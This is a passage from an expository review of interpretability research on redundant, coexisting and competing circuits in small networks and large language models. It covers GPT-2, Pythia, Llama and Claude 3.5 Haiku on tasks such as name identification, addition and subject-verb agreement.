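Vigouroux and Sharkey then applied parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into simple pieces and looks for the fewest that reproduce the network's output on a given input. In their version, a catch-all component holds the rest of the weights. The decomposition missed many of the attention pieces, which ended up in the catch-all.

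The method has a safeguard against leaving out parts of the network that matter. It ablates the unused pieces and the catch-all by whatever amounts do the most damage, and it requires the output to stay the same. This exposes a missing part that the network needs, but not a redundant one, because the output is the same with or without it.

To look for hidden spares, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed each piece from the full network and, separately, from a stripped-down network made only of the pieces in use. If the catch-all contains a spare for a piece, removing that piece should do little harm to the full network and much more to the stripped-down one. In the toy network, this test flagged many attention pieces.

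They also tried the test on two language models. In a 12-layer model, they had isolated the pieces that complete the Python phrases "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The test showed no sign that the decomposition had missed redundant mechanisms, and deleting the pieces specific to either phrase completely suppressed its usual completion, as one would expect if no other mechanism could take over. In a four-layer model, where they had isolated the pieces for CSS (the language that styles web pages), the test suggested that the decomposition had missed some redundant mechanisms.

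The test works only when the backup component compensates almost completely for the removed one. Otherwise, the removal also disrupts the full network, and the two effects are no longer comparable. The test therefore applies to only a small fraction of components, and finding no redundancy with it doesn't rule out partial redundancy.

### Helpers outside the textbook circuit

Some parts of a network look redundant because they aren't in the expected algorithm, but the network does worse without them. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) found such parts in transformers with five attention layers and no MLPs that had learned two-hop induction. In this task, the sequence contains the pairs A B and B C and ends with A, and the network has to look up A to find B, then B to find C.

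Musat and colleagues had shown that, under idealized conditions, training changes such a network only along a limited set of directions in its weights. Each direction stands for a simple action, such as attending to the previous position. This network had 1,428 such directions. They removed directions one at a time, choosing those whose removal raised the loss least, until any further removal would have pushed the loss above a set limit. In both networks, four of the surviving directions made up the standard induction circuit. They called the other surviving directions "aiding" directions.

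| What they kept | Accuracy, first network | Accuracy, second network |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| All 1,428 directions | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| The surviving circuit | 0.922 (7 directions) | 0.844 (5 directions) |
| The four standard directions | 0.594 | 0.719 |

The paper's main text describes the aiding directions' contribution as marginal, but its appendix describes it as much more than a slight refinement, and the numbers support the appendix. An investigator who stopped after recognizing the four standard directions would have a familiar algorithm that does the task far worse than the network.

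Removing the aiding directions reduces accuracy by a third, so they are complementary rather than spare. Musat and colleagues suggest instead that these directions make the circuit slightly redundant by using several paths at once. The directions may matter less in the intact network, because the loss was measured after removing more than 1,400 others, some of which might have compensated.

Their search also has the ordering problem from the OR example. It tries directions in random order and accepts the first removal that raises the loss by no more than 1%, so when two directions are interchangeable, it removes whichever one it tries first.

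Another experiment by Musat and colleagues could hide coexistence altogether, because its procedure selects a single circuit even if two work. A transformer with three layers and one head per layer has room for three versions of the simpler one-hop circuit, one for each pair of layers. To decide which version had won in each training run, they kept only one version at a time and picked the one with the lowest loss.

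### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

A search can also return many circuits from a network too small to hold many mechanisms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Theirs had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit.

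They worked in both directions:

- **From circuit to algorithm.** They ran every sub-network on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. There were 535.8 consistent readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.
- **From algorithm to circuit.** They took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. To test a place, they overwrote its values with those from another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

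As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first direction and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit with one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

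Six neurons can't hold 85 separate mechanisms, so most of these circuits must overlap heavily. Adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, which raises the count without revealing anything new. The count is better evidence of how permissive the tests are than of how many mechanisms exist. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not solve the problem in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

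### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues searched for multiple circuits in GPT-2. They treated the model as a graph in which about 32,500 edges carry information between attention heads, MLPs, the input and the output. They looked for a small set of edges that could do a task with all other edges set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first result.

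For indirect object identification, this gave two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges used by either, about twice the overlap of two random sets of the same sizes. The penalty accounts for much of the difference between them, since two searches without it, from different random starts, overlapped by 18.5%. Across 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

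But these circuits don't behave like A and B in the OR example. When Chen and colleagues removed either one from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. Removing the smaller circuit leaves 1,193 of the other's 1,289 edges in place, so a true spare should have kept the model working. The 96 shared edges may be vital to both circuits. Or the remaining circuit may work only when the thousands of edges outside both circuits are also switched off.

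The two circuits also have a 64% overlap in attention heads and MLPs, so they differ mainly in which connections between those parts they include.

Circuits vary even when the search method stays the same. ACDC, a widely used search program, tests edges one at a time and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC considered the heads within a layer, which doesn't affect the model's computation. The resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, as expected when a search has to choose between interchangeable parts.

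### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also present a theorem about when two circuits with little overlap must both reproduce the full model's predictions. It needs four main assumptions:

- Each edge adds a term to the model's running total, and removing the edge removes only that term. This leaves out the normalization layers that real transformers have.
- Near the model's normal operation, the edges' effects on the logits simply add up, apart from a small error.
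- On every prompt, the model's top logit leads by at least some margin γ, and cutting the model down to a circuit changes every logit by less than γ/2.
- Two sets of edges with little overlap make nearly the same total contribution to the logits.

The last assumption is close to the conclusion. The proof supports that assumption with a counting argument, which sorts all possible circuits into bins by their effect on the logits. If there are many more circuits than bins, some bin must contain two circuits with little overlap.

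But two circuits in the same bin are only guaranteed to be close to each other, and both could be wrong. Their closeness to the full model comes from the third assumption, not from the counting argument.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. In the proof, each attention head and each MLP is one removable part, so GPT-2 has 12 × 13 = 156 parts and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Each logit on each prompt at least doubles the proof's limit on the number of bins. Even with only the logits of the two names, the condition can't hold for 78 or more prompts.

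The theorem therefore explains how a model could have several valid circuits, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the searches.

### Several mechanisms or several samples

Such results may mean either that the model contains several mechanisms that can each do the task, or that it contains one mechanism with many interchangeable connections and each search returns a different sample of them.

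In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues found evidence for the second reading. They tested five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model saw five words and a target, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and had to produce the target. They sorted words into four bands by how common they are. For each model, they ran ACDC three times on each band and three times on a mixture, which gave 75 circuits in total.

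Circuits from different bands looked different, but so did repeated searches within one band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether these differences affected what the circuits did:

- **Transfer.** They took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, so the "specialized" edges helped almost equally everywhere.
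- **A shared core.** Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.
- **Interchange.** They replaced the model's internal state on words from one band with its state on words from another. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time.

These tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and give a memorized answer after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different parts for the two rules, and the same search and tests found both structural and functional differences.

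The result still doesn't establish how many mechanisms there are. It shows that the circuits carry out the same computation, but so would two separate copies of one algorithm. For example, two Clock circuits at different frequencies would pass a transfer test, even though you can remove either and leave the other intact. A better argument against separate copies is that removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero. But each removal also took out the shared core, which several copies might depend on.

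A more decisive test would leave the shared edges in place and remove only the edges unique to one circuit, then only those unique to the other, then both sets. It would compare each removal with removing the same number of edges from elsewhere in the network. If the circuits are two separate mechanisms, removing either set alone should be harmless, and removing both should break the behavior. If they are samples of one mechanism, the damage should depend on how many edges are removed, or come mainly from removing the shared ones. In GPT-2, Chen and colleagues removed the shared edges along with the rest of each circuit, so their result can't distinguish between these two explanations, though it is evidence against fully independent backup circuits.

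### Attempts at a remedy

Joint ablation directly addresses the OR problem, and a result in GPT-2 shows why it is needed. Chen and colleagues looked for edges common to many circuits and found three that form a path from the input through the first MLP and a late attention head to the output. This path alone gave the right name 86.7% of the time. They then removed its three edges from the otherwise intact model.

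| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| all three | 31.2% |

A researcher who ablated the edges one at a time would have dismissed all three. But the edges aren't simply backups for one another, because cutting one already breaks the path. The harm from a second cut must therefore come through other connections of the same components. The accuracy of 31% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model outputs the wrong name more often than the right one.

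Joint ablation is practical only after another method has narrowed down the candidates. GPT-2 has about 530 million pairs of edges, and three-way redundancy would require testing triples. One way to find candidates is to repeat a search with a penalty for reusing edges, which in the OR example would find B after A. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead ran the same search several times and kept the edges that most runs selected. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points and helps identify stable structure, but a majority vote can discard a backup mechanism that the search usually deletes.

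Researchers can remove a whole subspace without listing the redundant copies of a mechanism. This method exposed spare circles in Schiffman's modular-addition networks, where he could rank the directions by importance. The GPT-2 and Pythia results don't show whether it would work in a language model, because their circuits consist of edges between whole components.

Méloux and colleagues propose stricter standards, under which an explanation should account for all of the network's internal states and anyone who leaves a part out should give a causal reason. In the OR example, an investigator who had settled on A would have to justify leaving out B. If the network still worked without A, that would show the explanation is incomplete.

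## Whether untidy small networks preview large models

The GPT-2 and Pythia experiments leave open how many separate mechanisms a language model contains. Researchers can take a modular-addition network apart almost completely, so it is tempting to use small networks as a guide. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Outside a narrow range of favorable training settings, small networks end up with mixtures of mechanisms.
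2. Developers train large language models outside that range.
3. The causes that produce mixtures in small networks also act in large ones.
4. Large language models should therefore contain mixtures too.

Published versions are more cautious. Zhong and colleagues concluded from modular addition that "even simple learning problems can admit a surprising diversity of solutions", but they left the models people use to later work. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that three language models add with the Clock. They also note that the Pizza shows how many solutions are open even to a one-layer transformer, and write that the Clock "could be one method of an ensemble".

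The boldest conclusion comes from the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), who call language models "pervasively polyphonic" in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. They mean that many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability combine or compete to produce each output. They base this mainly on evidence from inside language models. They treat findings from smaller models as "possibility proofs", which show that a transformer can form general procedures but not that a particular large one has.

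The premise about small networks is too simple because it groups together mixtures of mechanisms that have different causes. Only leftover memorization is tied to scarce data, weak weight decay or short training, so only the prediction that large models will also contain leftover memorization depends on their being trained under unfavorable settings.

### Repetition, weight decay and training length

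Companies publish little about how they train their strongest models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) gives the training settings for GPT-3. That model is old, but comparing it with the main modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues is still useful.

| | Modular-addition network | Largest GPT-3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 40,000 | 0.4 to 3.4, depending on the source |
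| Updates | 40,000 | roughly 100,000 |
| Weight decay | 1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | at most 0.00006 |
| Shrinkage per update | 0.1% | at most 0.0006% |
| What an unused weight keeps by the end | practically nothing | more than half its size |

The last row gives the total shrinkage from weight decay over the whole run for a weight that gets no gradient from the loss. This total matters because cleanup depends on weight decay having enough time to act. Such a weight would shrink to about 1% of its size during the small network's cleanup phase alone, but in the largest GPT-3 model it would persist through all of training.

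This supports the premise about training settings, but size is not the whole reason. The smallest GPT-3 model had ten times the learning rate of the largest and about six times as many updates, so an unused weight in it would have shrunk to almost nothing. How much weight decay a language model has had depends on its training settings.

The accounts of what weight decay does after memorization assume that the training loss is close to zero, which leaves weight decay as the main force on the network. A language model's loss never gets that low, whatever the settings, because text is partly unpredictable. The mathematics behind cleanup therefore doesn't directly cover language models. The same effects could still occur in them, since Schiffman's small networks also had one prediction they could not master, and the copies inside them still multiplied.

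### Can a model memorize what it sees once?

One objection is that small networks repeat their training data far more often than large models do. A modular-addition network trains on the same 3,830 pairs thousands of times, and a stored answer lowers the loss on every pass. A language model trains on most passages only once. Storing a passage that never recurs does not lower the loss later in training, so little keeps a memorizing circuit in place.

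The objection is sound for passages that occur only once, and it makes small networks a poor guide to how much a large model memorizes. But many passages recur. GPT-3 was trained on its Wikipedia text 3.4 times over, and web pages contain text copied from one another. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. They also found that models are more likely to memorize a passage the more often it is duplicated.

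Repeating training data can also damage general mechanisms. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) trained an 800-million-parameter model with 0.1% of its data repeated 100 times. It performed only as well as a model half its size, and its ability to copy from earlier text was especially damaged. This is direct evidence that stored examples and general circuits can compete inside a language model.

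The same fact can also recur in training text when no passage is repeated. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, and a sum like 7 + 8 appears in many documents. A model that goes through the text once could therefore be trained on easy sums many times. A large sum such as 4,817 + 2,966 may hardly appear at all, so training could favor storing some answers and computing others.

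However, a language model has to memorize much of what it stores because no rule could supply it. A person's birthplace is one example. The networks trained on wrong labels had to memorize those labels for the same reason. Such memories are not evidence that cleanup failed, so the comparison applies only where a rule would have been enough.

### Memorizing a source instead of its examples

An experiment on in-context learning shows that memorization doesn't require repeated examples. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences made from ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of K Markov chains, random processes in which the current symbol fixes the probabilities for the next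 one. The chains stayed the same throughout training, but the sequences were drawn from them at random.

The network could predict the next symbol in four ways:

| | Using how often each symbol occurs | Using which symbol follows which |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | predict the symbols that are common in this sequence | predict what has followed the current symbol in this sequence |
| **Memorizing** | use the counts to recognize a training chain, then look up its stored probabilities | use the pairs to recognize a training chain, then look up its stored probabilities |

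Only the general methods work on a chain the network was not trained on. The memorizing methods predict well from less of the sequence, but they require the network to store all K chains in its weights.

Gibson and colleagues found that the network used all four methods, depending on the number of chains and the length of training. It always began with the general method based on counts.

| Number of training chains | What happened next |
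|---|---|
| Few | The network memorized the chains, using counts and then gradually pairs |
| Intermediate | It jumped to the general method based on pairs, then drifted into memorizing |
| Many | It jumped to the general method based on pairs and stayed there |

They then traced the circuit behind each method by ablating one connection at a time. In both methods based on pairs, the first attention layer looks at the previous symbol. In the general circuit, the second attention layer then finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads what followed them. The memorizing circuit instead pools the pairs into a summary of the chain, which later layers use to retrieve the stored probabilities.

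The lower boundary between these outcomes depends on which circuit forms faster. The upper one seems to come from limited capacity, because above it the network can't reliably encode and retrieve the chains. As the number of chains approaches that limit, the time before memorization replaces the general method grows roughly as one over the square of the remaining distance to the limit.

The experiment partly answers the objection about text seen once, because a small number of sources encouraged memorization. It also shows that the order of events in grokking is not universal. At intermediate numbers of chains, the network learns a general rule first and memorization then replaces it, so more training makes the network less general.

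The study by Gibson and colleagues is weaker evidence for coexistence. The circuits mostly operate one at a time, and the study doesn't show two of them producing one answer together. Early in training with many chains, the network's output resembles two methods at once, but Gibson and colleagues attribute this to both methods giving nearly equal probabilities to every symbol. The closest parallel to Clock and Pizza is theoretical. In a simplified model, the memorizing circuit's design can generalize as well as the other circuit's, so two different mechanisms could in principle reach the same best prediction.

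### Symmetry and room

The causes of extra copies may not carry over to large models. Modular addition has an unusual symmetry: if p is prime, multiplying every number in the table by the same nonzero constant gives another correct addition table, but turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. No frequency is therefore better than the rest, and with p = 113 the network can learn any of 56 equally good versions of one algorithm. Schiffman's explanation of why extra copies form relies on these equivalent versions. Few natural tasks have anything like them; for example, there is no obvious set of 56 equally good ways to decide between "is" and "are".

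Small and large networks also differ in spare capacity. A modular-addition network has only one task, so a redundant copy of a circuit takes nothing from other tasks, but in a language model with a vast number of tasks, the copy uses capacity that could lower the loss elsewhere. On this reasoning, competition for capacity should remove redundant copies and encourage tasks to share circuits. Sharing could also hinder cleanup, because a circuit that serves several tasks is hard to remove even after one of them no longer needs it.

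Queloz and Beckmann expect a wide range of tasks to favor mixtures of mechanisms, because it makes many partial or conflicting signals more likely to form. These signals can coexist unless something cancels them, since attention heads and MLPs add their results to a shared running total. Queloz and Beckmann also cite 2026 work by Huang and colleagues, according to which extra capacity lets larger models learn rare tasks, while smaller models mainly learn common ones. If so, some of a larger model's extra capacity goes to new tasks rather than to more copies of the mechanisms for old ones.

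These arguments support different conclusions, and none of them settles how much redundancy to expect. Addition is the best place to look for evidence, because researchers have studied it in both small networks and large models.

### Rules of thumb or circles

The first detailed account of individual neurons suggested that language models add in a very untidy way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Meta's open model Llama3-8B, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They first identified the attention heads and MLPs that together accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure. They then examined the MLPs of the later layers, where the answer first appears, and found that about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

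Many of these neurons follow simple patterns. One responds to subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics", in which each heuristic slightly raises the right answer's logit, and their combined effect determines the model's answer.

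To test this, they switched off one type of neuron at a time. On problems that the type should help with, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. Most answers stayed correct because each problem draws on several types. Switching off neurons from all the types relevant to a problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other neurons.

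Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether one mechanism replaced another during training, as in grokking. They examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to the end at step 143,000. At each point, removing the 25 most relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. The model seems to have relied on the same kind of mechanism throughout and refined it gradually, with no sign that the heuristics replaced an older method. This is evidence against a simple repeat of memorization followed by cleanup, but the model first became good at arithmetic at step 23,000, so they could have missed an earlier phase. They considered it unclear whether regularization would produce something better than heuristics.

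Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models, two of which were also in the earlier study, and described their finding as an algorithm. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. All three represented numbers on a generalized helix, the researchers' term for a combination of a straight line and circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

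To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a problem with one number changed, then inserted the model's internal state for the original number. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34. Inserting only the nine-part helix approximation raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. MLPs in the middle layers build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

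Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock, but their experiment supports only a broader description, addition with waves of several periods. They could not isolate the step that turns waves in a and b into waves in a + b, which is where Clock and Pizza differ.

That description is compatible with much of the bag of heuristics. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 resembles a single crest of a much longer wave. Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as only part of the explanation. Still, a set of crude rules and a set of circles may often be two descriptions of the same neurons, in which case it would be a mistake to count them as two coexisting mechanisms.

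### Periods that can't replace one another

The circles in language models aren't interchangeable with one another, though they look like the copies in modular addition. When a model adds two numbers, a wave of period T gives the right answer a lead of 1 − cos(2πd/T) over a wrong answer d away. The table shows this lead for the periods that researchers have found in Llama.

| Period | Lead over the next number | Lead over the number ten away |
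|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.0079 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.19 |

Short periods separate an answer from its neighbors but can't tell 14 from 24, while long periods can tell 14 from 24 but separate neighbors poorly. The language model's circles are therefore mostly complementary, with roles that follow from writing numbers in base 10. With a prime modulus, by contrast, every frequency gives the correct answer the same set of leads over the wrong answers, in a different order. The language model's circles do overlap somewhat, because those of periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit, which the circle of period 10 also encodes, but all three add to the margin.

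*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) confirmed part of this in Llama-3.1-8B. It identified two neurons in layer 18 that track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off just those two moved probability from the right answer to neighboring answers of the wrong parity, which is consistent with the first row of the table.

### One adder for four tasks

The same study tested whether related tasks have their own mechanisms. Llama represents months as twelve points on a circle, and it represents weekdays and hours in a similar way. Feucht and colleagues found that it answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not move around the circle of months, as the modular-addition networks might lead one to expect.

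The evidence comes from taking the part of the model's internal state that holds the result of a months question and inserting it into an ordinary sum. The model then produced the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never output a month. States from questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers. In 63% of tests on months questions that the model got wrong, it had still computed the right sum, so the error came in converting the sum to a month.

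The addition happens largely in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. By the same selection rule, 16 neurons mattered for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. Switching off the 28 cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%.

The four tasks largely share one circuit rather than each having its own, as one would expect if competition for capacity encourages sharing. The model still represents months, weekdays and hours as circles, but it doesn't seem to calculate with them. At the position where the answer forms, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find these circles until layers 22 to 25, after the addition was done. So finding a representation that would suit an algorithm is poor evidence that the model uses that algorithm.

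The result doesn't rule out other mechanisms. Guessing would get about 1% of the sums right, so an accuracy of 24% without the 28 neurons means something else in the model can still add. It might be a backup, or part of the same mechanism that the selection rule missed. Feucht and colleagues suspect they missed neurons with long periods, because keeping only the 28 hurt performance most when both numbers were large. They also had to amplify the waves tenfold to steer the model's answers, which suggests other signals influence those answers too.

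The distinction between the small-network algorithms is less clear in Llama's neurons. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two signals together, unlike the neurons in the modular-addition networks. On the months, weekdays and hours tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons read a different number through each signal. The MLP can therefore do much of the multiplication that attention was supposed to do in the Clock algorithm. On ordinary sums, however, all 28 neurons mixed the two numbers in both signals. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and warn against assuming that others work the same way.

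### Two paths to 95

Parallel paths are clearest in a commercial model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. According to Queloz and Beckmann's description of the results, the model uses parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path uses stored associations between problems and answers to estimate that the sum is around 92. Another uses only the last digits to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

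The two paths do run at the same time, but neither can replace the other. Without the estimate, the answer could be 85 or 105, and without the last digit, it could be 91 or 94. Queloz and Beckmann therefore treat the paths as parts of one computation, not as two circuits for the same task. The table of periods shows the same division, with one signal for rough size and another for the last digit.

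The estimating path also shows how memory and calculation can complement each other, instead of one being left over from the other. In a small network with residual memorization, stored answers are at best unnecessary on unseen pairs. In the estimating path, stored associations supply something the digit path lacks, so an investigator who took them for incomplete cleanup would be wrong.

When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but the tracing showed a different method. The tracing also has limits, because it replaces parts of the model with units that are easier to interpret and puts whatever these units fail to reproduce into an error term.

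### One axis for singular and plural

The best evidence against widespread mixtures comes from subject-verb agreement. Schiffman looked for the mechanism behind it in three sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. These six models range from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and the four families were trained on different data. In every model, he found a single direction in a late layer that controls the choice between singular and plural verbs.

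He measured subject-verb agreement as the probability that a model prefers plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| What he did to the direction | Score across the six models |
|---|---|
| Kept it and removed everything else | at least 0.91 |
| Removed it | at most 0.25 |
| Reversed it | at most 0.10 |

For "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. A prompt's position along one model's axis also correlated with its position along another's, at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 across families.

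A single direction was both sufficient and necessary for agreement in six large models, which would be unexpected if large models were mixtures of mechanisms throughout. The result is hard to reconcile with an independent backup for agreement downstream of that direction. It is weaker evidence about earlier stages, where several mechanisms could each work out whether the subject is plural and write the result to the same direction. A choice between two kinds of verb also needs only one dimension to express, although, as Schiffman notes, nothing guaranteed that one dimension would be enough to control it.

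If the removal left no information about number in the state, the score would be about 0.5. A score of 0.25 or less means that the rest of the state still carries that information but favors the wrong verb. The cause might be a weaker, misleading mechanism that the main one normally overrides, or a side effect of the removal.

The same six models gave different results on indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the GPT-2 experiments. Near the end of the sentence, Schiffman found 7 to 21 dimensions that were sufficient for the task, but removing them left the behavior largely intact. He had to intervene at two positions in the sentence to disrupt it. Across both positions, 6 to 51 dimensions were sufficient, depending on the model, while the smallest set that was also necessary had 16 to 143. His modular-addition networks had shown the same gap after extended training,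 and he suggests the cause may be the same.

That is the most direct link so far between copies in a small network and redundancy in large ones, but it is based on a resemblance. Nobody has tested whether weight decay causes the gap in language models, as it seems to in his modular-addition networks. The gap could also arise because the task has several steps that leave traces of the answer in different places.

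### That mixtures occur, and which ones

Large models do contain mixtures of some kind, but work on small networks deserves limited credit for this conclusion, because evidence from language models supports it independently. Researchers found backup heads in GPT-2 in 2022, before anyone had described the Pizza algorithm for modular addition. Queloz and Beckmann also cite cases in which mechanisms compete. In one, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that language models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

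The conclusion is also easy to satisfy. A model with thousands of abilities counts as a mixture if just one of them relies on two mechanisms, so the single axis for verbs doesn't refute the claim, and ten similar findings wouldn't either. The preview argument would be informative only if it let us predict which tasks have mixtures and of what kind.

Small networks have been a poor guide to the specific algorithm a large model uses. The months questions are the closest thing in ordinary language to the small networks' task, and Feucht and colleagues call a modular algorithm the natural hypothesis for how a model would answer them. Llama instead uses base-10 addition and then converts the result. It is also surprisingly bad at explicit sums modulo 7, 12 and 24. Work on small networks gave reason to expect that waves would be useful for arithmetic and that several periods would work together,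 but not that the periods would be 2, 5 and 10, that four tasks would share one adder, or that a separate path would estimate the answer from memory.

The proportions of mechanisms in a large model are even harder to predict from small networks. In the two-circuit model, the balance between a rule and memorized answers depends on quantities that no one has measured for a task inside a large model. Redundancy also varies between tasks within the same model, and a researcher who had studied modular addition would have had no reason to expect one dimension for verbs and as many as 143 for names.
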